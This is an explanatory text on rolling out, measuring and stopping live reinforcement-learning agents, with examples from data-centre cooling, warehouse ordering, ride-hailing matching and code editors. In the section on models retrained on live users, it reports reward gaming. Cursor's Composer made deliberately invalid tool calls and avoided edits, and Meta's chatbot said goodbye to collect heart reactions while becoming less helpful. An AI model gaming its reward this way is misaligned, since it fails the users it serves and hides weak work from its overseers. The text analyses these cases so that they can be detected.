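How the savings are averaged affects what these percentages mean for the electricity bill. Suppose the plant spends 40 percent of its time in mild weather, when the agent cuts power from 200 to 170 kW, and 60 percent in hot weather, when it cuts power from 400 to 380 kW. The savings are 15 and 5 percent, which average 9 percent when weighted by time. Total energy use falls by only 7.5 percent, because the plant uses more energy in the hot hours. The paper does not specify whether the engineers averaged percentages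 or amounts of energy.

The savings are also reported without margins of error. Three months of alternating days give about 45 days per controller. If daily energy use still varied by 15 percent after the correction for weather and load, the estimated saving would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A result of 9 percent would be compatible with a true saving of 5 percent or 15 percent.

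The safety results are less precise. Luo and colleagues chart how often each controller kept readings within each limit at one of the sites. They conclude that the agent did so most of the time, at a rate "comparable" to that of the old rules. Both controllers broke some limits, in part because the limits were too tight. The results are therefore evidence only that the agent was about as safe as the old rules. The rates also do not measure how large the violations were.

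The trials also cannot show which part of the system produced the savings. The engineers tested the model's inputs, the exploration, the rules for the number of chillers and the revised limits only in combination. Testing one part would have meant running two versions of the agent side by side for long enough to cover different weather, which was not feasible in three months. The savings grew during the trial, but over the same period the agent collected more data, the engineers fixed software and the weather changed. A manager who copied the algorithm without the months of work by cooling experts could not assume the same savings.

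### Google's data centres

The agent's core algorithm was similar to one that Google had used in its own data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that Google began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings. Operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the next version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it predicted the energy use of many possible actions, eliminated those it was not confident about, and checked the best ones against the operators' limits. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time.

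Google reported an improvement of 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later. These figures are not directly comparable to the 9 and 13 percent, because Google measured them against past performance instead of alternating the two controllers. An operator credited the system with making good use of winter conditions, so some of the increase may have come from the season. Google had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings for safety, which limited the possible savings.

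Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of possible actions and the controller picks the best one. The public description of the system supports this doubt, since it does not mention exploration or explain how the system learned from its own actions. The system's similarity to the later agent is evidence that it did use reinforcement learning, but this evidence comes from engineers at the same companies.

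The server-floor experiment is easier to classify as learning from exploration, although it also used predictive control. Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could cut the floor's cooling costs by about 9 percent, partly by keeping the floor slightly warmer. They based this estimate on about a day of operation at each setting and a week under the old controllers, and said a precise figure would require longer experiments.

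### Later live trials

More recent work has tried to avoid live exploration. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent entirely on logged data and let it control cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Their logs were also narrow, so they built physical knowledge into the model, such as which cooling units affect which sensors, and kept the agent's actions close to those in the logs.

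The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. Zhan and colleagues report that the units used 14 to 21 percent less energy relative to the servers' consumption, with no observed safety violations. The researchers selected periods with similar server loads to compare, which is weaker evidence than alternating days would provide. They compared some results from September to November with the old controllers' performance in May. In a longer test, the agent ran four units for two weeks in June and the old controllers ran them for the next two weeks.

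The efficiency measure also leaves out the energy used to chill the water. The agent slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly more, which saves electricity in the server room but can make the chillers work harder. Zhan and colleagues expect the extra energy use to be small.

Zhan and colleagues tested individual components on a smaller system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Removing one of the physical constraints from the model reduced the energy savings in six-hour tests. Two competing learning methods kept energy use low but let the air get too warm. Zhan and colleagues' agent was the most efficient method at all three server loads tested, and it kept the air within the temperature limit. Researchers can therefore use a small copy of a plant for tests that would be too slow or risky on the real one, though the results may not hold in a room with 11 interacting units.

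Another approach is to test policies on a digital twin, a simulation that receives current data from the plant. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine such a simulation with expert checks before a policy reaches the plant. In case studies based on a real data centre's cooling system, they report energy savings of up to 4.09 percent without violating service requirements. They also cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

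Building trials give mixed evidence on how well simulated results transfer. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent by Silvestri and colleagues that, in simulation, used 29 percent more energy than an ideal predictive controller while controlling temperature similarly well. In a real building over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The agent was compared with a different controller in each setting, so these results do not show that it did better in reality than in simulation.

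*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the two methods, but for heating. Each method controlled the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the learning agent saved 20.9 percent of the energy (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3 percent) and predictive control saved 18.1 percent (4.4 to 30.9 percent). These intervals are too wide to show which method saves more.

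The researchers estimate that setting up the learning agent in another house would take about six days of work, compared with nine for predictive control. But the occupants reported discomfort three times under the agent, once while it was first adapting and twice about halfway through the month. The agent kept the house cooler, which probably accounts for some of the energy it saved.

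## Rolling out, measuring and stopping a live learner

The cooling agent ran the whole plant on the days it was in charge. A warehouse can instead hand over a few products at a time, so the manager can find faults before much depends on the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical rollout. Developers first test a policy on held-out data, in a simulator and in a digital twin. They then run it silently beside the existing controller and later give it a small share of live decisions. The policy takes full control only after they have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the existing controller.

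### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new policy receives live data and records what it would do, while the baseline policy places the actual orders. The new policy's mistakes therefore don't affect those orders. The manager can look for orders in the wrong units, decisions that arrive after a supplier's deadline and orders that would break a limit.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured what shadow mode adds to tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, when software components are updated. The case study was robots and other embodied agents. Sandbox tests caught 60 percent of the detected faults, and shadow mode caught the other 40 percent. Instability in how components retry failed operations appeared only in shadow mode, where the timing was live. The split depends on the mix of faults in that experiment, so it may differ in a warehouse.

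Shadow mode can't show the effects of the agent's own orders. Suppose a product sells 30 units a week. The baseline policy orders up to 40, so it starts each Monday with 10 units and orders 30. The agent would order up to 60, so in shadow mode it proposes 50 units every Monday. After ten weeks, the log shows 500 units proposed against 300 ordered, which looks like severe overbuying. In live operation, the agent would order 50 units once and 30 a week after that, or 320 in all. The manager should therefore judge each proposal separately and use a replay for the totals.

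### The first live orders

Next, the agent takes over a small, randomly chosen share of the products, and the rest stay on the baseline policy as a comparison group. Random choice avoids the bias in Alibaba's pilot, which used products that were performing badly.

Before the first live order, the manager writes down what will end the agent's control. For the warehouse, the rules might be:

- If data are missing or the agent misses the ordering deadline, the baseline policy places that order.
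- If the agent breaks a strict limit, such as the cold store's temperature, all its products return to the baseline policy at once.
- If the agent exceeds its loss budget, or a statistical test indicates a loss, its products return to the baseline policy and a person investigates.
- If the planned end date arrives without a clear gain, the trial ends.

These rules should apply even when the average result is good. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that automatically proposes, tests and judges changes to a recommender system. A change may raise an internal score but worsen users' long-term experience, or do well in a small slice of traffic while damaging a guardrail metric, a measure the operator wants to protect. The system therefore rejects changes that fail the guardrail checks, even if they look successful in a live test.

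The manager should also rehearse switching back to the baseline policy. Changing the software takes a moment, but the baseline policy starts with whatever stock the agent left, and the trial's accounts should include the cost of holding any excess.

### How long the test takes

The time a trial needs depends on the number of products, the variation in their profits and the smallest change the manager wants to detect. If weekly results are independent, the number of weeks is about

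(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² · (1/m + 1/k) / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of profit per product-week, m is the number of products in the trial, k is the number in the comparison group and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size d.

The warehouse has a σ of $200, and the manager wants to detect a change of $10 per product-week. The weekly loss allowance of $2,000 allows 20 trial products if each could lose $100 a week. With the other 980 products for comparison, the formula gives a trial length of 160 weeks, or 3,200 trial product-weeks. A larger comparison group would hardly shorten the trial, because the 20 trial products cause 98 percent of the uncertainty.

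If each trial can lose at most $10, the same $2,000 covers 200 products. With 800 products for comparison, the test takes about 20 weeks, or 4,000 trial product-weeks. It uses more product-weeks because the comparison group is smaller, but it finishes eight times as fast. The warehouse's maximum possible loss falls from $320,000 to $40,000.

This comparison assumes a $10 change in both designs, but small trials usually have small effects. Two extra units of the fresh product, for example, can lose at most $8 and gain at most $12. If the average gain is only $5, the 200-product test takes 78 weeks instead of 20. A bolder order that risks $100 might change profit by $100, and a test on 20 products would detect a change that large in about two weeks. Small trials are therefore best for fine adjustments to a policy, but a few bold ones can answer a bigger question faster if the business can afford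 and reverse their worst outcome.

Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. Events that affect every product equally, such as a holiday, cancel out when the manager compares the two groups, but lasting differences between products do not. Suppose the correlation between one product's profits in any two weeks is 0.1, because some products are always more profitable than others. After 20 weeks, the chance of detecting a $10 change is about 38 percent instead of 80. Even an endless test would raise that chance to only about 52 percent, because the same 200 products would stay in the trial group. The manager can reduce this problem by subtracting each product's average pre-trial profit from its profit during the trial, or by swapping products between the groups halfway through.

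### Checking the results every week

Few managers would wait 20 weeks without looking at the results, but checking repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate. The rate for an ordinary test rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent if the manager checks after each of 20 weeks and stops at the first significant result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, with typical tests, someone who keeps checking without an end date is certain to get a false alarm eventually. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports that repeated checking can more than double the false-alarm rate with 10,000 observations, a common size for online experiments.

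A sequential test allows any number of looks. One version suits the warehouse's 200-product trial. The manager starts with a score of 1 and each week multiplies it by

e^((10D − 50)/250),

where D is the average profit per comparison product minus the average per trial product, in dollars. The 250 is the variance of D, or 200²/200 + 200²/800. The multiplier is a likelihood ratio. It expresses how much more probable the week's result would be if the agent were losing $10 per product than if it made no difference.

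If the trial products earn $30 less than the others, the multiplier is e, or about 2.7. Three such weeks in a row bring the score to 20.1. A week with no difference multiplies the score by 0.82. If the agent makes no difference, the expected score next week always equals this week's score, and by Ville's inequality the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The manager can therefore check every week, return the products to the baseline policy as soon as the score reaches 20, and still have at most a 5 percent chance of stopping a harmless agent.

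The test also responds faster to larger losses. On average, the test takes about 17 weeks to stop an agent that loses $10 per product-week and about two weeks to stop one that loses $50. It may never stop an agent that loses less than $5, because the score then tends to fall. The loss budget has to catch these small losses if they add up.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which no attribute had any effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while sequential tests kept the false positive rate below 5 percent. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service at Adobe that applies the same idea to live experiments. The service reports a confidence sequence, a range that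 has a chosen probability of containing the true effect at every look.

This freedom requires a wider range. After 20 weeks of the 200-product trial, an ordinary 95 percent range extends about $6.90 on either side of the estimate. A standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest around that time, extends about $10.70.

The range also describes the average effect across all versions of the agent that ran during the trial. If the agent retrains each week, the latest version may be better or worse than that average. To measure one particular policy, the manager has to pause learning during the test.

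### Widening the trial

The manager can use the lower end of the range to decide how far to widen the trial. If the trial products earned $10 a week more than the others, the lower end is a loss of $0.70. Giving the agent all 1,000 products would then put about $700 a week at risk, well within the allowance. If the two groups earned the same, the lower end is a loss of $10.70, and 800 products would put about $8,600 at risk. The agent should then keep its 200 products or give them up.

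A possible schedule for the warehouse follows. The last column uses the sample-size formula and assumes one test at the end of each stage.

| Stage | Products under the agent | Length | Change in weekly profit per product it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 0 | 4 weeks | None |
| First live orders | 20 | 4 weeks | $63 |
| Measured trial | 200 | 20 weeks | $10 |
| Half the warehouse | 500 | 8 weeks | $13 |
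| Regular operation | 800 | Every 20 weeks | $10 |

The first live stage can reveal broken software and disastrous orders but very little about profit. The half-warehouse stage tests whether larger orders still fit in the cold store when many products are involved. A small trial can't show this, because 200 slightly larger orders may fit easily when 500 would not.

In regular operation, 200 products stay on the baseline policy so that the manager can tell if the agent gets worse. If the agent earns $10 more per product each week than the baseline, this comparison group costs $2,000 a week in lost profit. A group of 50 products would cost $500 a week, but the manager would need 66 weeks to detect a $10 change.

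### Lyft's switchback experiment

A comparison group is useful only if the trial does not affect it. Such an effect is called interference. Suppose a ride-hailing company has enough drivers to serve 100 of 120 requests an hour. It splits its riders into two equal groups and tests a method that finds drivers faster on one of them. That group's completed rides rise from 50 to 55, and the other group's fall from 50 to 45, because both groups use the same drivers. The test shows a 22 percent advantage, although total rides are still 100. Interference can also hide a benefit. If the new method leaves drivers better distributed around the city, riders in both groups get faster pickups, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

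*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft had this problem when it introduced a learning system for matching drivers with riders. Every few seconds, the system collects the open requests and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. The value of a match includes the fare and the change in the driver's expected future earnings. Suppose a driver in an area worth $225 in future earnings could take a $20 trip to an area worth $200, or a $12 trip to one worth $230. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip is worth 20 + 200 − 225 = −$5 and the second 12 + 230 − 225 = $17, so the system favors the $12 trip.

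The system updates these area values continuously from the latest fares, positions and matches. When demand in Miami rose on New Year's Eve and drivers were scarce, the estimated values rose too, then returned to normal within days. Earlier systems typically learned from historical data and kept the same values for about a week.

Lyft tested the system in 2021 with a switchback experiment, which turned it on and off for all drivers and riders in a region at once. In a simplified version of the design, the 168 one-hour windows in the first week are paired in order. For each pair, a random draw decides whether the first window uses the new system, and the second gets the opposite setting. In the second week, every window gets the opposite of its setting in the first, so each hour of the week occurs once with the new system on and once with it off. Each region has its own random draws. The analysts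 discard data from just before and just after each switch.

One-hour windows were too short for the real test, so Lyft needed windows of more than four hours. The new system could move drivers only by giving them trips that riders had requested, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to it. With six-hour windows, for example, each region has 28 windows a week instead of 168, and half of each window may be unusable. The experiment ran for a month across Lyft's markets.

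The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent, rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides rated five stars rose by 1 percent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. The company extended the system to all its regions in late 2021. Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, give no margins of error, but the test compared the two systems under similar conditions and measured the whole market.

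The experiment is weaker evidence about exploration. As Azagirre and colleagues describe it, the system makes the best matches according to its current values, updates the values and repeats. They mention no random matches and no bonus for uncertain areas. The system can learn without them because riders' requests vary and take drivers all over the city. An agent that sets order quantities gets that kind of variation only if it varies the quantities itself.

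The warehouse could also run a switchback, with all 1,000 products alternating between the agent and the baseline policy. A change of $10 per product would show up after about 13 usable weeks. But stock ordered under one policy is still on the shelves after a switch to the other, and discarding the first two weeks of each four-week window would extend the test to 26 weeks. The agent would also control all 1,000 products during its weeks. If each trial could lose $10, that would put $10,000 a week at risk, five times the weekly allowance. If only a few products affect one another, such as different brands of gloves, it is cheaper to assign them to the same group.

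### DiDi's results by city

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi built a similar system that made matches every two seconds and updated its values every ten. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week test in five cities that alternated between the learner and a standard short-sighted method every three hours.

| City | Change in drivers' total income | Change in completed share of requests | Observations |
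|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.98% | +0.26% | 4,456,166 |
| II | +1.26% | +0.68% | 6,075,712 |
| IV | +0.28% | +0.45% | 1,036,612 |
| V | −0.74% | −0.82% | 469,739 |
| VI | +0.15% | −1.10% | 189,366 |

The average change in income, weighted by the number of calls, was 1.34 percent. Cities I and II account for 86 percent of the weight, so the smaller cities have little effect on the average. In City V, all the reported measures got worse. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps less where drivers and riders are sparse. The result could also be due to chance, which is hard to judge because they report no margins of error. Either way, a company rolling out the system city by city could keep City V on the old method until it had more evidence.

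In late December 2021, DiDi fully launched the system in one major city, which left no comparison group there. The researchers instead combined data from other cities in the region that still used the old method to estimate the expected trend, and found that the launch city did about 5.3 percent better. This figure is not directly comparable to the 1.34 percent, because it measures an undisclosed mix of outcomes in one city over a short period that began around the holidays.

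The researchers attribute part of the gap to switchback experiments, which usually underestimate long-term effects. This is plausible because, if DiDi's markets took as long to settle as Lyft's, they were still adjusting for most of each three-hour window, and the paper does not mention discarding any data from that period.

One component of DiDi's design was supposed to explore deliberately. To avoid matches that would probably be cancelled, the system needs a minimum probability of completion. An upper confidence bound method was meant to try 41 thresholds between 0 and 30 percent and learn which worked best. DiDi could not deploy it at scale because its infrastructure could not easily supply up-to-date overall results every minute. The live gains therefore came from a system that kept learning but, like Lyft's, did not deliberately explore. Uber also feeds learned driver values into its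 matching engine but improves them through periodic retraining, according to its *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*.

### Models retrained on live users

Software companies can retrain a model several times a day because their users respond within seconds or minutes. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

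In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward of a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. The training method, a policy gradient, needs a policy that acts partly at random, so Tab explores on live users. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer only for a moment, so these trials do little harm and are mostly reversible.

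The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. For the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from interrupting users less.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and responses came 10.3 percent faster. The post gives no margins of error.

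Composer also found two ways to get more reward without doing better work. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply.

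Jackson and colleagues argue that such reward gaming is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulator, because real users notice when the model fails them. This helps only if someone measures more than the reward, which kept looking good in both cases. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, claims that learning directly from users' behaviour reduces the gaming that can occur with a reward model, a separate model that predicts users' reactions. In its live tests, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent and the reward model by 0.54 percent. Cursor's experience shows that real feedback can also be easy to game if the rules for counting it have gaps.

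Meta measured one such effect in its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart ("Love") reaction. About 0.1 percent of replies receive one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested them on randomly assigned users.

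| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A manager who saw only the Love reactions would have released the version with the largest fall in helpfulness.

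The 9.7 percent gain is also less certain than it appears. Han and colleagues give a 95 percent range equivalent to about 0.7 to 19 percent, but they treat the million prompts per version as independent. Some users send many prompts and react more readily than others. If this raises the variance by a fifth, the result is no longer statistically significant. The 28 percent gain would remain clearly significant after a correction of that size.

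A fast update cycle makes every version harder to evaluate. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 672 versions in the 20 weeks that the warehouse needs to measure one policy. Tests before each release can catch serious faults, and a long comparison can measure the average effect of many versions, but nobody can measure a small loss from a single version.

### Signs of trouble

Delayed harm can look like success at first, because weekly profit rises while customers who have had bad experiences order a little less or stop renewing their contracts. These effects can take more than a year to develop, so the warehouse's 20-week trial could end with a gain before most of the harm appears. The manager should track customers as well as products, and keep doing so after the agent takes over. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, which is long enough to show whether they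 dislike an edit but too soon to show whether it will cause a fault next year.

Drift makes the agent's forecasts less accurate, so a range that should contain 95 percent of outcomes may contain only 85 percent. If profit falls equally in the trial and comparison groups, the cause is probably something both share, such as weaker demand, and returning to the baseline policy would not help. If profit falls only under the agent, either the agent has failed to adapt or a recent update has made it worse. The manager can tell which by running the agent's previous version in shadow mode on the same data.

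In a feedback loop, the agent's actions change the data the manager uses to judge it. Suppose customers ask for 100 units a week and the warehouse supplies 90. The agent then stocks less, some customers stop asking, and the warehouse supplies 76 of the 80 units they still request. The share supplied has risen from 90 to 95 percent, although sales have fallen by 14 units a week. A ratio that improves while its denominator shrinks is a sign of this problem.

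*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models. A model's average score can rise because users send it more of the requests it handles well, even if it handles no request better than before. Users may also respond to novelty at first. Some improvements appear only after people learn what a new model can do, so a very short test can miss a benefit as well as a harm. The manager can separate changes in how people use the system from improvements in the policy itself by also testing both policies on a fixed set of past cases.

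A standard formula based on entropy can measure how far an agent's range of actions has shrunk. An agent that uses five order quantities equally often has five effective choices, but if it uses one of them 96 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, it has about 1.25. Some narrowing is normal, because an agent should use bad actions less as it learns. Narrowing becomes a warning when profit has not improved relative to the comparison group, or when the agent stops doing something the operation needs, as Composer did with edits. It also leaves later versions of the agent with little evidence about the abandoned actions. The manager can set a minimum rate for each reversible action and investigate whenever the agent would otherwise go below it.
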